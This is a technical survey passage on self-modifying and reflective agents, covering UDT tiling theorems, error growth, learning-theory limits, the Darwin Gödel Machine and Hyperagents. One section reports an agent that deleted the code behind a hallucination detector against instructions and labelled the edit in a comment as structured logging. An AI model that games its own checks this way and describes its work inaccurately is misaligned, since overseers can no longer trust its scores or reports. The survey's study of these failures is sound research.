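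Demski and colleagues define trust between two agent-moments, each of which is an agent at the moment of a single decision. One trusts the other if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent might trust its later self given one list but not another. The definition also covers separate agents. A person trusts an AI system in this sense if they have no reason to want its decisions to be different. A system that trusts people doesn't interfere when they change it.

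To compare an agent that modifies itself with one that doesn't, Demski and colleagues pair every self-modifying action with a lookalike. If the action is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, the lookalike is the robot faking the alteration well enough to fool any observer. Each self-modifying action also comes with a list of the responses it forces. One can then rewrite any policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its lookalike and writing the forced responses directly into the policy. Repeating this until no self-modification remains gives the effective policy, $\text{eff}(\pi)$, which produces the same outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues have to assume that this process always ends and always gives the same answer, and they also assume that every modification works as intended.

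Rewiring the second response to green and pressing green, for example, has the same effective policy as simply pressing green twice.

No tiling theorem can hold in every environment, because an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Demski and colleagues therefore assume policy fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Modification independence served a similar purpose in the model of Everitt and colleagues, but policy fairness is more permissive because it lets a payoff depend on what the agent would do after an observation it never makes. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* uses the same criterion, calling a problem fair to an updateless agent if the agent's payoff depends on its behaviour "given any kind of sense input". Counterfactual mugging is fair by this standard, since Omega rewards anyone who would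 pay, however they reach that decision.

Given policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy $\pi_m$ that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy includes none, so working out the effective policy a second time changes nothing: $\text{eff}(\text{eff}(\pi_m))=\text{eff}(\pi_m)$.
3. So $\pi_m$ and $\text{eff}(\pi_m)$ have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.
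4. Every self-modifying policy therefore has a rival that is just as good and leaves the agent alone.

The agent may still be indifferent between the two. This indifference is less worrying than the one that left the ignorant chess agent free to ruin itself, because here the agent has correctly accounted for what it will do after the modification.

Demski and colleagues find their own theorem unsatisfying. The agent fixes all its responses in a single calculation, so it never has to trust itself at another time. The calculation is also impractically large. With 30 possible observations and two actions for each, the agent would have to compare more than a billion policies. Realistic agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises, and the Vingean principle requires that they be trustworthy before they have done it.

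### Five assumptions for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 is a better test of trust because it chooses each response while still uncertain about its other responses. But it sometimes has reason to modify itself, as in the button problem, so any theorem to the contrary must exclude problems of that kind.

Demski and colleagues first prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each action in it to be at least as good as its own action. Suppose the agent strictly preferred a self-modifying action. The agent's effective policy is just as good overall as its own policy, so by assumption the ordinary action in the effective policy is at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. This proof is valid but explains little, since it derives the agent's trust in its decisions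 from an assumption that the agent already thinks well of them.

Their main theorem, Theorem 3, replaces that assumption with five others that make the agent reason about its own decision procedure:

- Limited self-modification: each modification forces exactly one response, to a different observation from the one at which the agent makes it, and the forced response can't be another modification.
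- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its lookalike, on the supposition that the agent's policy already contains the forced response.
- Faith in joint argmax: consider the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent expects to do at least as well by supposing that its second response is "whichever one belongs to the best pair" as it would with the actual pair.
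- Action coordination: the agent is certain that its best response to the second observation, taken alone, also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at the second observation, though it needn't know which action the rule will select.

An adjourned chess game illustrates the proof. An agent chooses a move in the morning and will face a difficult position in the evening. In the morning it could also rewire itself to make a particular rook sacrifice in the evening. Let $V(a)$ be the expected value of the morning action $a$, and $V(a,b)$ its expected value supposing the evening move is $b$. Let $a_m$ be the rewiring, $\hat a_m$ its lookalike and $\bar b$ the sacrifice. In the maxima below, $a$ ranges only over ordinary actions.

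1. By fine-grained fairness, $V(a_m)=V(\hat a_m,\bar b)$. Say this is 0.6.
2. Another morning move may suit the sacrifice better, so this is at most $\max_a V(a,\bar b)$, say 0.65.
3. Another evening move may be better still, so this is at most $\max_b\max_a V(a,b)$, say 0.8.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least 0.8 from its best morning move if the evening move is "whichever one belongs to the best pair".
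5. By action coordination, that description picks out the same evening move as "whichever one UDT 1.0 selects", so the value stays the same.
6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will make the move UDT 1.0 selects. Supposing it adds nothing, and the value is just $\max_a V(a)$.

The rewiring is therefore worth 0.6, while the best ordinary morning move is worth at least 0.8. The agent can compare the two without having to predict its evening move. The same reasoning applies to any modification that meets the assumptions, so UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers such a modification.

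### Which assumptions carry the weight

The argument depends mostly on line 4. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

Ordinary probability makes the demand even stricter. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will choose a bishop move in the evening and a 40 per cent chance that it will choose a knight move. Given its best morning move, the game is worth 0.8 if it chooses the bishop move and 0.7 if it chooses the knight move. Leaving the choice open is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76. By fine-grained fairness, modifying itself to choose the bishop move is worth 0.8, so the agent has a reason to do so. An average can equal the highest value only if every move with a positive chance has that value. To have no reason to modify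 itself, the agent must therefore be certain that it will choose a move its present estimates already rate as best, so thinking further in the evening can contribute little.

The problem comes partly from fine-grained fairness. If the agent will choose the bishop move only if a long calculation favours it, then learning that it will choose that move is good news about the position. Hard-coding the move this morning gives no information about the position, so it ought to be worth less than 0.8. *Probabilistic Tiling Preliminary Attempt* makes the related observation that when an agent doesn't know what a policy will do, letting the policy act can have a higher expected utility than any particular action. For example, if a safe has a thousand possible combinations, a successor that can work out the right one is worth far more than a guess at any one of them. A theorem built on this difference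 might not need line 4 in its present form, but it would need an account of how an agent compares a forced action with a chosen one.

The limit to one response per modification matters just as much, because an agent can have almost no reason to change any one of its responses and a strong reason to change two together. In a three-press version of the button problem, the agent gets $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise. It gives each of its other presses an independent 99 per cent chance of being red, so pressing red now is worth about $4.90. Wiring in one later red press would raise this by 5 cents. Pressing green and wiring in one later green press would be worth only 10 cents, because the remaining press will almost certainly be red. But pressing green and wiring in green for both later presses would be worth $10.

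Theorem 3 doesn't cover building a successor and handing control to it, because that replaces every later response at once. Demski and colleagues think a better theorem could greatly relax this limit. They expect some restriction to remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

Action coordination rules out the button problem for an agent that expects to press red. In an appendix, Demski and colleagues give an earlier proof that relies on a stronger assumption, that knowing one response never changes which response is best elsewhere. The button problem violates this assumption even for an agent that expects to press green, because learning that the other press was red would make red the better choice.

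The proof also nests expectations, since the agent estimates the results of its own later estimates. Christiano's reflective probabilities could make the nested expectations consistent, but no program can compute those probabilities. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

### Replacing exact knowledge with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption behind line 4. It is an undated draft that cites a manuscript from September 2025, self-published on the personal website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who works on AI alignment and quantitative finance. Its longer proofs need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

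Its first step is easy to verify. Let the agent undervalue its future choice by at most some amount $\varepsilon$, so that line 4 holds only with $\varepsilon$ added. The proof uses that line once, and every later line is an exact equality, so the error reaches the conclusion without growing:

$$V(a_m)\le\max_a V(a)+\varepsilon$$

In the chess example $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, and the agent would give up at most 0.04 to wire in a move.

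The draft then has the agent face the same pair of decisions repeatedly. The agent uses a learning method that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2023. The agent tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict a reward, and it learns to discount those that overestimate the reward. Under the draft's assumptions, the average of $\varepsilon$ over the rounds so far shrinks to zero. Similar arguments cover errors in lines 5 and 6, and the sizes of these errors add to the total.

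An average error that shrinks to zero is a weak guarantee when a single edit can be permanent. An agent could make a large error in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever. In the first million rounds it would make only 20 such errors, and its average error would be tiny. But each time it might want to rewrite itself, and after one rewrite the theorem might no longer apply to it.

The draft also keeps the limit of one response per modification, and it needs a further condition to make the agent's separate choices fit together. It could assume that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another, and that one of its responses is best whatever it does elsewhere. It could instead use a weaker condition that the agent can check from its own estimates, but this guarantees only the best result among the situations that satisfy it.

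The remaining option is for the agent to explore, trying every pair of responses infinitely often but ever more rarely. It then discovers that pressing green twice pays $10. It can learn what a modification would be worth without soldering anything, by trying the lookalike together with the response the modification would force. Exploration requires each pair to keep the same average payoff, and it doesn't help an agent that gets only one attempt or might not survive a bad experiment. The learning agent also compares its estimates for every pair before choosing either response. This is a small version of UDT 1.1, and it brings back some of the single calculation that Demski and colleagues wanted to avoid.

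### Modifications that may go wrong

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), addresses a different weakness. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he explains that the earlier work treated self-modifying actions as a separate class that always succeed and have known effects. In the later paper, every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the case of the Mars rover, which had no action labelled "modify myself". Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

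The idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested after a talk by Demski that separate instances of a UDT agent might communicate. Demski (2025) recalls, in notes on writing the paper, starting with an informal proof sketch that was wrong, then discarding several drafts while testing how much Anthropic's Claude 4 could help with the details.

### Where the prior comes from

All of these theorems take the prior $p$ as given. UDT depends on the prior far more than the older theories do, because an updateless agent must keep consulting what it believed at the start, while causal and evidential agents can act on what they believe now. Demski concedes in *Coherent Care* that having to supply a prior is a real drawback. UDT gives the best procedure for each suitable problem once someone specifies that problem's prior, but it doesn't give one procedure that is best for all of them.

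It is also unclear how much mathematics the prior should contain. Suppose Omega decides between heads and tails by checking whether the millionth digit of pi is even. An agent that follows UDT has a reason to pay if its prior leaves the digit open, but not if its prior already includes the digit.

For an agent with limited computing power, the earliest beliefs may be close to worthless. A logical inductor can start with almost any prices because it has not yet done enough computation to correct them, and an agent that forever honoured the commitments those prices favour would be bound by arbitrary starting values. Demski and Martín Soto built a version of UDT for such agents, but Demski and colleagues judge that it "is not a very good one", and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

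Even an observation is hard to define here, because an agent can change its mind just by thinking longer. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's whole list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence that states all of a logical inductor's prices is longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far, so it has no price yet. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished remedy adds prices for these long sentences, so that each day's change of mind counts as learning a fact about the inductor. The added rules are too loose, because an agent could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given every change of mind probability zero.

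LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes another proposal, which lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. It is a response to the complaint that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

Demski has since moved away from perfecting the decision rule. According to the page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now studies agents that update in the ordinary way, hoping to model more closely what happens in leading AI laboratories. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

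## Imperfect agents and systems that rewrite their own code

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps pursuing its original goal because it always picks the best action and knows what each modification will do. Real agents make mistakes, and an agent that makes one while rewriting itself may pass it on to every later version.

### How a small error can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the rest of that model but let the agent fall short in four ways:

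- An ε-optimiser may choose an action whose expected value is up to $\epsilon$ below the best available.
- A misaligned agent has a utility function that is off by up to $\epsilon$ at each step.
- An ignorant agent has probabilities for the next percept that are off by up to $\epsilon$.
- An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

Only the ε-optimiser can get steadily worse. Suppose its modifications will cost it $\delta$ from step $t$ onward, measured at step $t$. Discounting shrinks that loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, when the agent is choosing its first modification. The agent's choice at step 1 is within $\epsilon$ of the best, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\epsilon$, which gives

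$$\delta\le\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}$$

The right-hand side grows exponentially with $t$. The bound is informative only until it reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any agent in the model can lose.

For the chess agent, $\gamma$ is 0.9, careful play forever is worth 6, and careless play forever is worth 1, so the agent can lose at most 5 by playing carelessly. Suppose it tolerates errors of up to 0.05, which is less than one per cent of the value it expects.

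| Step | Value at step 1 of one unit lost from this step on | Largest loss the tolerance permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 31 | 0.042 | 1.18 |
| 41 | 0.015 | 3.38 |
| 45 | 0.0097 | 5 (everything) |

The agent could reach the last row by installing a program that plays carefully for 44 moves and carelessly from then on. Measured at the first move, the loss is only 5 × 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.048, which is within the agent's tolerance. Tětek and colleagues use a similar chain of policies, each installing the next, to show that their bound is close to the best possible.

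Heavier discounting makes the problem worse, since the permitted loss doubles about every 7 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9, compared with about every 69 steps when it is 0.99. The bound also applies only to the average loss, so the same agent could install a program that plays carelessly forever after an opening the agent expects to see one time in a hundred.

None of this matters to someone who really cares that little about later moves. But designers often discount the future because the distant future is hard to compute, and they would want the agent to play as well at move 45 as at move 1.

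Tětek and colleagues' comparison with agents that can't modify themselves depends on the assumption that such an agent is within $\epsilon$ of the best at every step, because the same decision procedure keeps choosing. But a fixed policy could also contain the schedule of 44 careful moves, and it would then do just as badly. Self-modification is dangerous here because it lets a fairly accurate decision procedure replace itself with an inaccurate one.

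### Why the other three errors stay the same size

A misaligned, ignorant or impatient agent still optimises perfectly, given what it believes and wants. It rejects any modification that would lead to worse choices by its own slightly wrong standard, so the standard it acts on never gets worse.

Suppose a misaligned agent's utility function is off by 0.01 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Its estimate of any policy's value is then off by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. It can overrate the policy it chooses by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. An ignorant agent whose probabilities are off by 0.01 loses at most about 1.7. These limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, with or without self-modification.

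A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.99. It must choose between a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps with nothing afterward, and nothing for seven steps followed by a reward of 1 at every later step. With its own factor, the agent values these options at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first, although they are worth 6.8 and 93.2 under the correct factor.

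Exponential decline is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every ε-optimiser will decline this way. Their agent can make any modification at any time, and nobody ever corrects it. They suggest studying agents that reason explicitly about their own error, which might be more reluctant to modify themselves. In the present model, that wouldn't necessarily help, because that reasoning would be subject to the same error.

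### Edits that outrun the evidence

An agent that learns from experience can also harm itself by modifying itself in ways that make it learn less well. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, using the standard theory of learning from examples.

A learner picks a hypothesis $h$, a rule for labelling examples, from a class $H$. The hypothesis's true risk $R(h)$ is its expected error on new examples, and its empirical risk is its error on a sample. The capacity, or VC dimension, of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if, for any margin and any level of confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to get within that margin of the best hypothesis in the class with that confidence, whatever process generates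 the examples.

The classical theory fixes the hypothesis class $H$ in advance, but a self-modifying learner can replace it. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the union of all the classes the learner could reach through edits it would accept, which they call the policy-reachable envelope, $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$. They prove that the envelope is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, by applying the classical theorem about fixed classes to it.

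In their example, the learner labels points between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree $d$ have VC dimension $d+1$, so with 20 examples and a polynomial of degree 19, the learner can match any labels, even those chosen by coin toss. With such random labels, it would score 100 per cent on its examples and 50 per cent on new ones. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit will approve each step toward that result.

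Wang and colleagues call this the utility-learning tension. The agent selects edits for their effect on its utility, judged on current evidence, and some of those edits remove the conditions under which learning is guaranteed. Adding features, memory or a more flexible architecture can have this effect, but changing the optimiser doesn't, because it only changes how the learner searches a given class of hypotheses. Cutting memory can also harm learning, because a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't learn the location of an arbitrarily large threshold.

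The theorem shows that an agent can lose its guarantee this way, but not that it will. Once a polynomial fits the examples perfectly, a higher degree can't improve the fit, so an agent that cares only about fit has no reason to raise the degree further. To prove that capacity grows without limit, Wang and colleagues assume a utility function that rewards capacity directly. Their agent also accepts any edit that it can prove will raise its utility immediately, while a more patient agent might foresee the damage.

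A system that loses the guarantee may still learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Learning theory also has a weaker guarantee, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the hypothesis. The class of polynomials of every degree satisfies this weaker guarantee.

### Two gates

Wang and colleagues propose a rule under which an agent can keep its guarantee while it modifies itself. Before looking at the validation data, a sample set aside for testing edits, the designers fix an envelope with capacity at most $K(m)$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. An edit must keep the learner inside this envelope. It must also reduce the error on the validation data by enough:

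$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le\hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau)$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the validation error, $\varepsilon_V$ is a margin that, with high probability, covers the gap between validation error and true error for every hypothesis in the envelope, and $\tau$ is the improvement the designers require.

Suppose $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.01. An edit must then cut the validation error by at least 0.05, say from 0.30 to 0.25. The old hypothesis has a true error of at least 0.28 and the new one at most 0.27, so the edit lowers the true error by at least 0.01. If the learner starts with a true error of 0.30 and the best hypothesis in the envelope has 0.10, it can accept at most 20 edits.

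With probability at least $1-\delta_V-\delta$, where $\delta_V$ and $\delta$ are the chances that the validation and training samples are misleading, every accepted edit helps, and the true error of the final hypothesis exceeds the lowest in its class by at most about

$$\sqrt{\big(K(m)+\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\big)/m}$$

This margin leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. If we also ignore $\delta$, 1,000 examples give a margin of 0.1 when the capacity is 10 and a margin of 1 when the capacity is 1,000. A margin of 1 is no guarantee, because the error can never exceed 1.

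The guarantee assumes that the agent can't edit the gates. If it could, it might loosen the ones that got in its way. To prevent this, either something outside the agent has to enforce the gates, or every edit to them has to pass further gates. The second option leads to a regress, which Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved.

The experiments so far are small. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, trained one classifier up to a fixed budget of updates and another for more than twice as long. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent, but the gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The same amount of corrective training then improved the first classifier by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44. In both comparisons the difference is smaller than the reported spread of the results.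 Both classifiers used the same hypothesis class, and neither modified itself, so the experiments illustrate the harm from overtraining but don't test the theorem about capacity.

### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine avoids errors of judgement by requiring a proof before every rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must therefore ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time and memory to find the proof. For some environments and utility functions, it can never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, since humans couldn't do much without a proof either.

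Engineers, however, improve programs without proofs, by trying a change and seeing whether it helps. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine on this principle in 2025, having concluded that most changes can't in practice be proven beneficial. For example, giving a coding agent a tool for running tests may confuse the language model that has to use it, even though the tool looks like an obvious improvement.

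The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every usable agent in an archive, beginning with the original one. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well. The agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

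The first agent solved 20 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, which require fixing problems in real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file, replace particular strings instead of overwriting the whole file, and make several attempts and choose the best.

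Both self-modification and the archive contributed. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. Schmidhuber's machine might have kept them because its test compares long-run utility, but only with a proof that they would lead to better results later.

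Some of the measured gain came from selecting agents on limited evidence, the problem that worries Wang and colleagues. During the Polyglot run, the system scored its agents on at most 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38 per cent of these, but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. Much of the improvement was still general. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, raising the score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

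### An agent that disabled its own test

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and result instead of running the tool. To detect this, they had the agents' code insert special markers whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector then found nothing, although the problem remained unsolved. Another agent scored 1.67 legitimately, in part by deleting imaginary tool calls from the output.

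This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, in which an agent improves its observations without improving the world. But the agent may not have been trying to cheat. The detection code was hidden from it, and it described the change in a comment as a switch to a more structured log. A system that selects by score will favour such an edit whatever the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the detection code.

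The goal-preservation theorem applies to an agent that compares possible futures by its current utility function. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed program outside the agents selects among them using past scores, so the episode is not a counterexample to the theorem. The system also doesn't have to meet the Vingean principle, because it runs each successor before relying on it. Testing can replace prediction only if the tests cover what the successor will do later. For example, the chess program that becomes careless after 44 moves would pass a 40-move trial.

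### Letting the system edit how it improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite this procedure too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. If a separate program improved the meta agent instead, something else would have to improve that program.

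The change matters most outside coding. Getting better at coding also makes an agent better at rewriting its own code, but getting better at writing poetry doesn't. Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding, and clearly better at predicting paper reviewers' verdicts and designing rewards for robots. They also gave themselves a persistent memory and a way to track performance. Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents evolved on reviewing and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents remained good at producing better task agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent.

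This is good evidence that a system can learn something general about how to improve itself, but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it isn't evidence of runaway improvement. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing parents. Keeping the scoring out of the system's reach is also one way to prevent it from changing the test that its modifications must pass.

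*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descent instead of the agent's own score. This criterion is closer to Schmidhuber's test, because a rewrite may be valuable mainly for the later rewrites it makes possible.

### Changing the harness and changing the model

Engineers call the prompts, code and tools around a language model its harness. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, represent an agent as a pair $(M,C_k)$, with a fixed model $M$ and a harness $C_k$ that changes from one version to the next. They ask when an agent can be confident that changing its harness to fix its failures hasn't made it worse overall.

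Let $Z$ be the current agent's failure rate and $L$ the improvement on failed tasks, counted as a share of performance on all tasks. Let $\delta$ now be the largest average change, for better or worse, that the designers allow on tasks where the agent was succeeding. The overall gain is then at least

$$L-(1-Z)\,\delta$$

Suppose the agent fails on 40 per cent of its tasks and an edit raises its average reward on those tasks by 0.2, so $L$ is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the average reward on the other tasks changes by at most 0.1, the possible loss is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the agent gains at least 0.02 overall. If it could change by 0.15, the possible loss would be 0.09, and the edit might lower the agent's overall average reward.

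Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so Cai and colleagues estimate them from a sample of users' tasks and adopt an edit only if it would still help after allowing for errors in the estimates. Each adopted edit has a small chance of being a mistake, and these chances add up over a long run, as they did for the agent that made 1,000 self-modifications. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, this method must keep the average risk per step below 0.005 per cent.

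The safeguard also puts a ceiling on the agent's performance, because when an agent already does well, any further gain is small and may not cover the losses the rule allows for. If the agent fails 5 per cent of the time, $\delta$ is 0.04 and the estimation errors add up to 0.03, no edit can pass the rule once the agent's average reward reaches 1 − 0.95 × 0.04 − 0.03 ≈ 0.93. Better edits may exist, but the agent can't verify them, much as a Gödel machine can't use an improvement it can't prove. Cai and colleagues can raise the ceiling by measuring each edit's actual losses instead of assuming the largest allowed. Even then, the smaller the gain, the more testing it can take to confirm.

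In the experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, only the harness changed. Harness edits can change a great deal, including the instructions an agent follows, but the same language model proposes every edit. Theories of reflective agents are mostly about replacing the reasoner itself, including its goals, beliefs and way of making decisions. The closest practical case would be a model that trains its own replacement. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their training code, but left this out of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments because training a model takes so much computing power.

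Cai and colleagues' inequality would still hold if an edit changed the model, because it only compares the rewards of two agents. Reliable estimates would be harder to get, because the validation tasks would have to reveal any change in the new model's goals as well as its skills, and a score for completed tasks may not show a change of goals.

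## Whether simple agents should be understood before reflective ones

Researchers who study self-modifying agents usually start with an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI or a program that searches for proofs, and ask what happens when it has to reason about itself. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it would be easier to start with something like a bacterium and leave reflection for later.

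### Bacteria before people

In 2021 Wentworth published a research plan whose first step was to understand agency in general, including in humans, cats, markets, trained neural networks and the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He wanted to determine whether *E. coli* has a model of the world or anything like a utility function. He thought MIRI had asked narrower questions because it wanted to design AI systems with certain guarantees, such as goals that stay stable under self-modification.

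Wentworth's main example was tiling. To him, an agent that copies itself looks like a first model of evolution. He would start with exact copies, then add small copying errors and compare the results with how real populations evolve. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff instead asked what one proof system can prove about the next, and that question has no obvious bearing on bacteria.

Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher and lead author on logical induction, replied that MIRI had been studying agency in general all along. He said its researchers knew that real agents look nothing like theorem provers, but theorem provers were the agents they could prove things about. He suggested that his real disagreement with Wentworth might be about how central reflection is to agency.

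Wentworth expects reflection to matter a great deal if AI systems rapidly improve themselves. But he thinks it will be much easier to analyse once researchers have answered some other questions:

- How can an agent's model of the world leave out most of the detail and still support reliable conclusions?
- How can the agent use such a model to work out what would happen if it acted differently?
- What makes a collection of physical parts an agent, separate from its surroundings?

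All of these questions apply to Emmy, who lives inside the world she has to model. If somebody could answer them for a bacterium, much of her difficulty might disappear before self-reference had to be addressed.

Wentworth conceded that impossibility results in logic and computing, such as Löb's theorem, are good reasons to expect the opposite. He said he would work much as MIRI had if he thought reflection was the tightest constraint on a theory of agency.

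Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, asked whether solving all of MIRI's problems overnight would count as progress on the general theory. Wentworth said it would, because he didn't expect anyone to solve them without that theory. He would expect a solution to the tiling problem to run into trouble in practice if it brought no deeper understanding of agency. But he didn't think the theory depended on solving MIRI's problems. Roughly, researchers could understand the agency of *E. coli* without fully understanding human agency, but they would have to understand *E. coli* to understand human agency. Garrabrant agreed with this asymmetry.

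Understanding reflective agents plausibly requires understanding simple ones, but not the reverse, since nobody needs psychology to explain how a bacterium follows a trail of sugar. But this settles which to study first only if the theory of simple agents still holds when reflection is added. A theory could describe bacteria perfectly and still have the wrong form for an agent that reads its own code.

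### What a theory of simple agents might miss

Extending a theory of simple agents to reflective ones can require changing its foundations, as it did with AIXI. To let AIXI model a world that contains itself, researchers had to add a reflective oracle, which changed the class of hypotheses the theory is built on.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that the characteristics of an embedded agent are entangled, so it is also risky to postpone studying one of them. For example, Wentworth's question about simplified models changes when the agent has to include itself in its simplified model.

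The tiling work adds another reason to study reflective agents early. Soares argued that the Löbian obstacle was worth studying as a symptom of a gap in existing models of reasoning. Bacteria never try to certify each other's reasoning, so a researcher who studied only bacteria would have no occasion to notice the gap.

Work on simple agents can still be useful for understanding reflective ones. AIXI's weighted mixture of hypotheses and the argument that it learns to predict well both carried over to the version with an oracle.

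Garrabrant also doubted that bacteria are entirely free of reflection. *E. coli* acts as if it were searching for actions that would be good if that same search chose them, though nothing inside the cell seems to work that way. He thinks the mechanism matters more than the behaviour, but that researchers are much closer to defining agency by behaviour than by mechanism. Wentworth replied that the fitness function of *E. coli* has some reflection built into it, as a human's does, but that humans differ in having an explicit model of themselves within their model of the world.

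### Judging an agent by its behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal together with the behaviour that best pursues it, allowing for some mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the probability that a weighted mixture of devices gives to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ the probability that a mixture of agents gives to it. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

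$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the contents of the square in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation, and a difference of 7 means odds of about a thousand to one.

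| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |
| Changes its target midway (agents have one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
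| Changes its target midway (agents may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The last two rows describe the same path. If agents can have only one goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If agents can switch goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent.

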